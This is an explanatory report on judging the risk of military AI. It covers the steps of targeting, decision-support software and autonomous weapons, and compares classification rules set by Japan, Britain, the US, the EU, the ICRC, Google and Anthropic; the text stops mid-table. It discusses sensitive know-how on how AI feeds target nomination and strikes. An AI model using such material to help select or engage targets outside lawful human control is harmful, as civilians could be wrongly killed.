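# Assessing the Risk of Military AI: Data, Autonomy and Role in Targeting

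## Military AI, the targeting process and the meaning of risk

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, in weapons and in the work around them. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, counts autonomous weapons, decision-support software, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis as military AI. The term therefore covers both a program that estimates when a truck needs new brakes and one that proposes which house to bomb. Few people would demand the same testing and legal review for both, but it is harder to say what makes one use acceptable with little scrutiny and another dangerous. The factors usually cited are where the system's data comes from, how much it does without a person, how close it is to the use of force,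 and whether it has open-source parts.

A military AI application is a particular system put to a particular use, so a risk assessment has to judge the use as well as the product. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, but in "auto-fire" mode the same battery engages without the operator. Users can change the role of software just as easily. US Army units plan artillery strikes with the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many streams of military data, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) propose extending it to ammunition resupply in *Beyond Targeting*.

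### The range of uses

Grand-Clément's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (2023), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), maps this range. It draws on military literature, interviews and an expert workshop to list 18 "upstream" tasks, meaning those that come before the final selection and engagement of a target.

| Area | Upstream tasks |
|---|---|
| Command and control | 1. Analyse targets; 2. Choose weapons and the quantity needed; 3. Assess weapon effects; 4. Estimate collateral damage and ways to reduce it; 5. Plan the mission; 6. Plan for contingencies; 7. Plan and adapt manoeuvres; 8. Assess the campaign's impact |
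| Information management | 9. Clean, filter and fuse surveillance data; 10. Analyse those data; 11. Analyse own, friendly and enemy capabilities; 12. Analyse terrain, infrastructure and civilian surroundings; 13. Summarise key points; 14. Pass information along the chain of command; 15. Secure information and communications |
| Logistics | 16. Supply and transport the deployed force; 17. Monitor the condition of people and equipment |
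| Training | 18. Train personnel and run simulations |

The table shows what AI could technically help with, not what armies have adopted. Its list of tasks is less dated than the capabilities Grand-Clément set beside them. In 2023, the experts she consulted disagreed about whether AI could already write reports automatically, which is now an everyday use of language models.

Upstream tasks can still be closely tied to violence. Task 1 includes picking out valuable people in a network from their communications, and task 4 includes working out when civilians will be near a building. Grand-Clément places both upstream because the software does not make the final selection or fire anything, but she notes that faster analysis here can speed up decisions about whom to attack. Her experts found that the benefits and problems of AI hardly differed across functional areas. Opaque reasoning, for instance,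 troubled them in both preventive maintenance and target identification. She also suggests that decision makers may accept AI upstream more readily because it is less visible there, a reason unrelated to safety.

### The steps of targeting

Much of the argument about risk concerns where an AI output enters the targeting process. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them, given the commander's objectives and the available means. The response may be a bomb, jamming, a cyber operation or even diplomatic pressure. Commanders are responsible for the process, but intelligence staff, planners, operators and military lawyers contribute. "Deliberate" targeting handles targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, while "dynamic" targeting handles those identified too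 late for the schedule and so leaves less time for everything described below.

Military manuals divide the targeting process differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases, while American air planners work through six stages, with 72 hours between the commander's guidance and the start of the missions. The versions share seven basic steps: find, identify, nominate, check, approve, attack and assess. In practice, the steps overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones.

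Analysts *find* something of interest by searching drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and reports. AI can sort and merge this material and flag anomalies. Analysts then *identify* what they have found. Image-recognition software can label a vehicle as a tank, or an algorithm can compare a person's habits with those of known fighters. Such a comparison yields a correlation, and a person may share a fighter's habits for innocent reasons.

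Staff then *nominate* the person, object or place as a target for others to consider. Software can generate and rank the list of targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe American air planners who manage their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, where a mix-up between versions can lead to the bombing of civilians or friendly troops. A shared database would therefore affect who gets hit, even if it did not generate or rank targets.

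To *check* a nomination, staff confirm the target's identity and military value, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and take legal advice. AI can simulate the blast or model how civilians move through the area. If the same tool supplies both the nomination and the estimate of civilian presence, the check is less independent than it looks. A commander with the proper authority must then *approve* the strike. Software may have no formal part in that decision, but Blanchard and Bruun observe that a ranking influences which potential targets the user sees and focuses on. Once a person has approved an artillery strike, Maven can pass the target data and the fire order directly to the guns.

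During the *attack*, AI may steer a weapon, track a moving object or, in an autonomous weapon, complete the target selection. Staff then *assess* the damage and may use software that compares images from before and after the attack. Their findings inform the next target list, so a mistaken report that a building is still in use can lead to another attack on it.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

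A decision support system is software that helps a person make a decision by sorting information, describing a situation, predicting what will happen next or recommending what to do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of modern military versions: taking in data, generating insights for a particular user, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that carry out a decision, sharing information, and connecting directly to other systems. Because these systems can automate steps after a decision and connect directly to other systems, they do more than advise, and a click on "approve" may start many automated actions.

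An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and engages targets without further human action. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed or some other signal, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of warship. The user does not choose the specific object it strikes, or the exact time and place. Such a weapon does not need AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as crude examples. The ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in "locking on" to a target defined beforehand, though governments define the category differently.

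In practice, autonomous weapons and decision-support software differ in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it hits the bus unless something intervenes. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, a person must believe it and act on it before any harm occurs. Blanchard and Bruun call the first path to harm direct and the second indirect. On the indirect path, the person is a safeguard only to the extent that they are able and willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should prompt doubt, weakens that safeguard.

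A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot take the next step until that person acts, as with a Patriot missile system in manual mode. A person is "on the loop" when the system proceeds by itself but the person can watch and stop it. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a person on the loop. Neither term describes the quality of the supervision, so an officer who approves a strike after a five-second glance still counts as in the loop.

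### Data provenance and openness

Data provenance is the documented origin and history of data, including who collected it, when, by what right, and how it was changed. For an AI system, this covers both the examples used to train the model and the live data it receives in the field. Either can cause failures on its own. A model trained on excellent pictures of desert vehicles may fail in snow, and a sound model will give poor results if its live feed is a week old. Good records let testers work out where to look for such failures, though they do not prevent them.

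People use "open source" loosely for AI models whose code, weights or training data are public. Open code is program text that anyone may read and reuse. Open weights are a trained model's published parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Open data are the published training examples. A developer can publish any one of these and withhold the others. An army that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, modify it and test it, but if the developer has withheld the training data, the army has no means of knowing what data the model was trained on.

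### Four example systems

Four invented but realistic applications make these distinctions concrete.

System A predicts engine faults in transport aircraft. It uses temperatures, vibration readings and repair records to estimate the probability that a part will fail within a set number of flying hours. A mechanic decides whether to inspect the engine. The system's task is number 17 in Grand-Clément's list and lies outside the targeting process.

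System B compares satellite images from different dates and marks structures that have appeared, disappeared or changed. An analyst then looks at each mark. The same output could help a relief convoy avoid a collapsed bridge or help an air force look for new missile shelters. The second use belongs to the "find" step of the targeting process.

System C nominates targets. It combines data on communications and movements with images, scores people or places against a profile, and produces a ranked list. An officer approves or rejects each entry.

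System D is an armed drone. A person picks the target on a video screen and orders the attack. If jamming then cuts the radio link, software on board keeps tracking the target and completes the strike. As long as the software never loses sight of the chosen vehicle, it is only carrying out the person's decision. But if the vehicle passes behind a building and the software has to find it again among others, it makes something close to a new selection without anyone watching.

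*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) also separately discusses intelligence processing (B), target nomination (C) and “last mile targeting” after a connection is lost (D).

### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on anyone who conducts an attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

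The ICRC stresses that these duties bind people, who cannot hand them to a machine. Its examples show why a stored profile is a poor way to meet them. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose, but it looks the same afterwards. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC campaigns for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and some governments reject its conclusions about what further rules the law needs, though they also accept the three duties.

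### Likelihood, severity and harm to whom

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. For a tool such as System C, a little arithmetic shows what goes into the likelihood:

expected wrongful strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

The number of wrongful strikes can be estimated as N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of nominations that go forward for approval, e is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong ones that people catch before an attack. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a tool produces 1,000 nominations, 5% are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. Five wrongful strikes follow. If reviewers tire and catch only half the errors, there are 25. Now suppose that engineers halve the original error rate, but the army processes ten times as many nominations. If reviewers again catch 90% of the errors, there are still 25 wrongful strikes, five times as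 many as in the first case, even though the tool is more accurate. An accuracy figure is therefore not enough to judge whether a use is risky.

Severity depends on who suffers the harm. Civilians come first in most of the legal debate, and a wrong nomination from C or a type D drone that follows the wrong vehicle could kill them. A military's own people are also at risk, because a fault that A misses may bring down an aircraft with its crew. Other errors damage the mission, as when A's false alarms ground half the fleet when troops need supplies. Making the alarm more sensitive reduces missed faults but grounds more healthy aircraft.

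The fourth kind of harm is to stability between states. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) lists miscalculation and unintended escalation among the dangers of rapid AI-enabled decisions, along with arms races and the spread of the technology to non-state groups. System B could contribute to this harm without any weapon attached, if it marked a new warehouse near a tense border as a possible missile shelter and a government believed it. The formula above is of little help with a harm that might happen only once, because nobody can estimate its likelihood by counting past cases, as an engineer can with engine faults.

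All of these harms also occur without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which both happened despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. A fair estimate of an application's risk therefore compares it with what the same force would do without it. This comparison is simple for A, because the aircraft fly anyway and the application changes only how mechanics choose which engines to open. It is harder for C, because a force that can nominate targets faster may also attack more of them.

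## How governments and AI suppliers classify military uses

A defence ministry seldom has the figures to estimate the expected harm from a system that nobody has built yet. Ministries therefore sort projects by features that an official can check on paper, such as whether the software sends data to a weapon or whether a person picks the target. Some AI companies also restrict how customers may use their models. These rules are good evidence of what institutions treat as a warning sign but weaker evidence of which uses are dangerous, because a ministry may also set a rule to reassure voters, attract contractors or exempt a favoured weapon from committee review.

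### Japan: the link to a destructive function

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's June 2025 *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* divides AI-equipped defence systems into high-risk and low-risk classes. Equipment is low-risk if the AI's output "does not affect functions possessing destructive capability" within the larger system that contains the equipment. All other equipment is high-risk and needs further review. The classification does not depend on the software's accuracy, its data or the number of people it could hurt.

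This sorting is the first of three stages. The second is a legal and policy review, in which officials and legal experts examine the concept before the project starts. They check that the equipment could distinguish military from civilian targets, avoid disproportionate attacks and allow for precautions, and that it is not a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". The ministry cancels projects that fail. Only projects that pass receive the high-risk label, so "high-risk" in Japan means allowed under close supervision, and forbidden weapons are in effect a further class. The ministry describes its rejection of fully autonomous lethal weapons as current policy, which it may revise as international talks proceed.

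The last stage is a technical review. Ministry staff with AI expertise check the project against seven requirements at milestones such as the start of the project, design approval, testing and the start of operations. For example, project managers must define the operator's role, take measures against excessive reliance on the software, and document the data and algorithms so that others can verify them later. An appendix lists suggested tools for this work, many of them open source, including a template for a "data card" that records how a dataset was created.

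Low-risk projects skip both reviews. Instead, the office running the project checks its own work against the same seven requirements at ordinary progress meetings.

Of the four example systems, the engine-fault predictor (A) is low-risk on any reading. The drone that finishes an attack after losing its radio link (D) goes to the reviewers, who would have to decide whether a person's earlier choice of target is enough human involvement. The target-nomination tool (C) is harder to classify because its ranked list doesn't destroy anything itself, and "larger system" can be read in two ways. If the term covers only C's own servers and screens, C is low-risk and its developers assess it themselves. If it also covers the guns that receive the approved targets, C needs the full review.

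The ministry's slide summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), pictures one family of uncrewed ground vehicles that carry supplies, evacuate patients, gather information and destroy enemy vehicles. Similar driving software could fall into different classes depending on what the vehicle is used for. The guideline covers only research and development, mainly of prototypes, and defines AI as machine learning. It does not cover finished software that the forces buy.

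The Japan Times pointed out that defence ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which makes objectivity hard to ensure, and that the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about AI data they regard as intellectual property. The ministry also has reasons to want the projects to pass. At the launch, the minister said the aims were to manage risk and to make the rules predictable for companies so that more AI goes into equipment (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, adds that Japan's forces are short of recruits and see automation as a remedy. He reads the guideline partly as an attempt to win over universities and firms that are wary of defence work, and to reassure allies about Japan's information security.

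The ministry's reviewers include lawyers, can see secret designs and can stop a project before it starts. They may also consult outside AI experts, but the ministry decides when that is necessary. This is stronger evidence that the reviewers are competent and have enough power than that they are independent. Publishing the number of cancelled projects would help address doubts about their independence.

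### Britain: the risk that remains after safeguards

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. Officials accept that a concept might be impossible to deliver ethically, but they think it much more likely that good design and suitable human involvement can make any given concept acceptable.

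Instead of sorting systems by type, project teams give each use an ethical risk rating that combines likelihood and impact. The rating determines who must approve it:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally a government minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

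When assessing ethical risk, teams must consider physical harm, political freedom, economic pressure, health, discrimination and several other factors for everyone the system affects, including the targets of military action. Human resources software is within scope because it directly affects people. A program that ranks soldiers for promotion could therefore receive a higher rating than System A, although neither involves a weapon. Teams must also refer an application to the ministry's AI policy unit if its ethical risk is high enough to require top-level approval and it either has "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, or is novel or contentious.

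The weakness of JSP 936 is that it bases the level of approval on residual risk, the risk that remains if all safeguards are in place and work as intended. For System C, the main safeguard is the officer who rejects wrong nominations. In the earlier made-up example, a team that assumes attentive officers expects five wrongful strikes, but there are 25 if the officers tire. The more a team trusts the human check, the lower it rates the risk, and a low rating keeps the decision away from the senior people who might question that trust. If teams instead rated the risk without safeguards, ministers would have to decide on nearly everything connected to a weapon, and making a system safer would not improve its rating. Rating the risk both with and without working safeguards would show approvers how much depends on them.

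JSP 936 has the firmest rule on data of the official schemes here. It requires teams to assure and record provenance from the point of collection until the data enter the AI, and to keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification. When the ministry uses foreign AI or foreign data, a senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. These requirements don't directly set the rating, but poor data could raise it by making a harmful error more likely.

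The covering note limits the obligation to comply by describing much of the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet meet the requirements should understand the risk and plan how to comply. Teams may also tailor requirements that do not suit their project if they assess the added risk.

### The United States: autonomy, with exemptions

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, classifies weapons first by autonomy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, used the usual definition of autonomous weapons, based on what they can do without an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected.

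The U.S. Department of Defense's revised *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers both kinds. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition.

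Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the fielding decision. Developers have to start again if they change the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures so much that the old approval no longer covers the weapon. The following weapons are exempt from senior review:

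- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises and the targets are "materiel" (objects, not people);
- autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

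A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, shooting at incoming missiles while its crew watches, appears to fit the exemption for defending bases. The exemptions show that, besides autonomy, the department considers what the weapon targets, whether it is used for defence or attack, whether someone is supervising it, and what kind of force it uses. There is a good argument for treating missile defence leniently, because it is easier to distinguish a missile in flight from a civilian than a man with a rifle, and there is little time to decide whether to fire. But crewed aircraft are also materiel, and a mistaken interception can kill everyone on board.

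The directive excludes unarmed platforms, mines, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and the department saw no need to include them. Excluding systems that are not weapons matters more for targeting. Considered by itself, System C is software, not a weapon system, so it needs no senior review even if it nominates every target in a campaign. System D is semi-autonomous and exempt from that review if it only keeps following the vehicle the operator chose, but there is a strong case for calling it autonomous if it may have to find that vehicle again.

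On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The stated reason is that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with bureaucracy while rivals fielded autonomous systems with little regard for oversight. The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable.

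Senator Gallego (2026) replied with a letter warning the defence secretary about a hurried revision that compresses testing or limits commanders' judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he raised civilian casualties and also wrote that a friendly-fire incident could lead an ally to withdraw the use of its bases or airspace. He argued that this gives an adversary a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

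Congress may settle part of the question by law. According to Liang, a draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would write the existing review process into statute. Designers would have to let operators intervene or end an attack, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang called the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

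### Scoring risks one by one

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* is a voluntary method for assessing the risks of any kind of AI. Its questions are meant to prompt discussion, not to serve as criteria for approving or rejecting a system. Assessors list the risks under six headings: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. They score each risk for probability and consequence, choose safeguards, and then score it again.

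The guide has four bands of probability (up to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%) and four grades of consequence, from minor to extreme. In its worked example, a "likely" event with an extreme consequence scores 12. Safeguards make the event "very unlikely", and the score drops to 4. These figures fit a simple product:

score = probability band (1 to 4) × consequence grade (1 to 4)

Assessors then add up the scores under each heading. If one AI system depends on another, they also add part of the other system's total. For example, if a system has a social-risk total of 7 and 30% influence on a second system, it adds 2.1 to the second system's social-risk total. This is useful for targeting, where an error in System B's image analysis can become an input to System C. The decision maker sets the acceptable limits. In one example in the guide, every risk must score below 6, every heading must total less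 than 30, and there must be no risk of harm to people or the environment.

The lowest probability band runs from about zero to 20%, so a one-in-a-million disaster and a one-in-six disaster both score 4. The score also depends on whether risk is assessed per nomination or per campaign. In the made-up case of System C with attentive reviewers, each nomination has a 0.5% chance of ending in a wrongful strike, which counts as very unlikely. Over a campaign of 1,000 nominations, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%, if the errors are independent. If the consequence is rated extreme, the same tool scores 4 per nomination and 16 per campaign. Totals also rise when an assessor splits one risk into three. The scores can structure a discussion within one project, but comparisons between projects mean little unless the assessors have agreed on these points beforehand.

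Data come first in the guide's order of priorities, ahead of infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the operation of the model. The reasoning is that assessors cannot expect to control risks in those areas if the data were poorly collected, cleaned and labelled.

### Rules between states

The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains the best-known risk scale for civilian AI, but Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exemption depends on purpose, so it covers an army's logistics software as well as its weapons. If an air force sold System A to an airline, the Act would apply to the civilian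 use, even though the software and its faults would be the same.

In 2023 the United States launched a looser standard, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By December 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. They pledge to put senior officials in charge of "high-consequence applications", which include more than weapons, and to use data sources that defence personnel can audit. This wording could cover System C, which the American directive does not. But the declaration is not legally binding, and governments decide for themselves which applications count as high-consequence.

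The ICRC wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, and since 2021 it has recommended that states prohibit some and restrict the rest. It would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it proposes limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and allowing use only where there are no civilians. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time.

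The ICRC supports a ban on targeting people for both ethical and practical reasons. It objects to letting sensor readings determine who dies, and a wounded or surrendering soldier is hard to recognise from those readings. Governments that oppose new prohibitions reply that existing humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons of any design, and that better sensors could in time spare civilians. This reply is stronger against the ban on targeting people than against the ban on unpredictable weapons, because a commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate. The Pentagon's exemptions draw a similar distinction between objects and people, but targeting people triggers a senior review rather than a ban.

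Discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, and a group of governmental experts has led them since 2017. On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Since the talks concern autonomous weapons, even a strict treaty might not cover decision-support software.

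### Lines drawn by suppliers

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video. In *AI at Google*, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2018) said the company would not pursue weapons, other technologies whose principal purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

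"Principal purpose" and "directly" are open to interpretation. Google's list would probably have excluded System C but could have allowed System B, which helps relief convoys as readily as bomber crews. Google removed the list in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis (2025) argued that democracies should lead in AI development amid global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Under its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Like the British ministry, it now judges each case individually. It can approve a defensive weapon that the old list would have ruled out, but outsiders can no longer hold the company to that list.

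Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but prohibited their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, according to Liang, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two restrictions. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including designating it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of military contracts on security grounds.

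Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a public statement in February 2026 that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but said such weapons might one day be important for national defence. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not kept pace with this ability. The government held that elected leaders and the chain of command decide how to use lawful tools, and that a contractor should have no veto. It also argued that a company able to influence its models after delivery could interfere with a military operation. The White House later adopted a general policy to address this concern in its June memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that forces depend on.

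The government's argument about accountability is strong, because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and someone would have to interpret "fully autonomous" in the middle of a war. The argument about interference is less specific to Anthropic, since any supplier that updates its model remotely has some power over it, whatever uses the contract allows. A supplier that has declared objections may, however, have more reason to use that power. This gives some buyers a reason to prefer open-weight models. Amodei's point about reliability can in principle be tested, and the result may differ from one model to the next. His point about surveillance is about whether the law is adequate, which improving the models will not settle.

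Two federal courts have ruled on designations of Anthropic made under different laws. In August 2026, a court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither ruling settles whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are acceptable uses of a language model.

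### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Criterion | Tiers | Who decides | What a tier triggers | Does data provenance count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025 guideline | Whether AI output affects a destructive function | Low-risk; high-risk; cancelled | The ministry; for low-risk projects, the project office | Self-assessment; legal and technical reviews; an end to the project | In the technical checks, but not in the class |
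| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Likelihood and impact of ethical harm after safeguards | Five ratings, minor to critical | Officials at the level set by the rating, up to ministers | A higher level of approval | Compulsory records; indirect effect on the rating |
| U.S. Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Autonomy, then target, supervision, purpose and type of force | Outside scope; exempt; senior review | Three senior officials at each of two points | Approval before development and before fielding | Auditable data sources for all covered weapons, but no effect on the class |
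| U.S. Department of Defense, Defense AI Guide on Risk | Probability and consequence of each risk | Numerical scores | The decision maker, who sets the limits | Referral upwards if scores exceed the limits | First priority, through data quality |
| EU AI Act | Exclusively military, defence or security purpose | Inside or outside the Act | Lawmakers, through the Act's scope | No duties under the Act for exempt uses | Not for exempt uses |
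| ICRC position | Predictability; whether the weapon targets people | Prohibit; restrict | States, by treaty | A ban, or limits on use | Not a criterion |
| Google, 2018 to 2025 | Principal purpose of injuring people; unacceptable surveillance | Excluded; permitted | The company | Refusal of the work | Not a criterion |
| Anthropic's two exclusions | Full autonomy in weapons; mass surveillance of Americans | Excluded; permitted | The company, by contract; disputed by the government | A contractual ban | Not a criterion |

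Nearly every scheme treats closeness to force or the absence of a person as a warning sign. Developers must document data provenance after an official has chosen the class. No scheme moves a use into a higher or lower class merely because it has open-source parts. Criteria built around weapons can miss surveillance. A program that tracks a whole population affects no destructive function, so it would be low-risk under Japan's test, and it is not a weapon system under the American directive. Only the schemes that consider other harms to people, such as JSP 936 and the suppliers' lists, clearly cover it.

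The schemes mostly agree that System A needs little special scrutiny, but they disagree about System C. The Pentagon's directive and the ICRC's proposed ban do not cover it. Japan's classification depends on how officials interpret one phrase, and Britain is likely to give it special attention because it contributes to kinetic effects. Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons would allow it as long as a person approved each target, whereas Google's old list would probably have ruled it out. A government can therefore truthfully report that it follows strict rules on military AI while its most consequential targeting software goes through ordinary procurement.

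### Compliance and results

Outsiders cannot tell from published rules whether anyone follows them. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Breaking Defense examined an official statement which implied that no weapon had yet gone through the senior review. The outlet reasoned that either no proposal had met the conditions for review or officials had waived it, as the deputy secretary may do "in cases of urgent military need". The first explanation could mean that the directive succeeded, because developers avoided risky designs when they expected a hard review, while the second could mean that the review was easy to avoid. Congress has since addressed these waivers in a section of the 2026 defence act entitled *Notification of waivers under Department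 of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

The UK Ministry of Defence has published more, in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Seventeen defence bodies had each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, and over half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry called its implementation "formative" and reported that every officer had identified a shortage of qualified staff as the main challenge. Local practice varied, which the ministry considered appropriate to the risks. The report is a self-assessment of organisational maturity and leaves out the wider effects of AI, so it contains no figures on errors, rejected projects or harm to civilians. It is still early to expect results of any kind from Japan, and Hinata-Yamaguchi describes its forces' progress with AI as modest and incremental.

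Compliance with a policy can also weaken without any change to its text. The American directive relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to judge whether weapons under the office's oversight have met testing standards. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Even perfect compliance would not prove that the rules reduce harm. Researchers would need to compare error rates and casualties in similar operations with and without a given review, and armed forces rarely release such data. A supplier has a similar difficulty if it cannot observe how its model is used on a classified network. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would provide some of the missing data if people outside the Pentagon could see it.

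## Risk scales proposed by researchers and officers

Because each ministry writes its own rules, the same target-nomination tool can face a full review in one country and none in another. Researchers and retired officers have proposed risk scales and assessment methods that any armed force could apply. None of the proposals includes casualty or accident figures showing that the systems it treats as riskier do more harm, so they can be judged only on their reasoning.

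### The five-tier scale of Panwar and Shanahan

Ravi Panwar, a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army, devised a five-tier risk scale for military AI and explains how he built it in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Panwar 2024). Experts from several countries refined the scale in a series of unofficial talks. One of these experts was Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of Project Maven, who published his own version in April 2024 as *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*.

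Panwar ranks systems by the harm that would follow if they malfunctioned or behaved unexpectedly. He is concerned with breaches of humanitarian law and unreliable performance in battle. His scale applies only to armed conflict, so it excludes terrorism and military pressure short of war. It does not yet cover cyber weapons.

Panwar's scale first separates weapons from decision support. AI-enabled weapons occupy the top three tiers, and decision support, including software for intelligence and surveillance, occupies the bottom two. This order follows from Panwar's starting premise that any weapon is riskier than a system that does not directly release one.

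| Tier | Panwar's version | Shanahan's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unacceptable: fully autonomous weapons that are nuclear, seek out people or keep learning in use | Excessive: AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons; possibly lethal autonomous weapons that keep learning in use |
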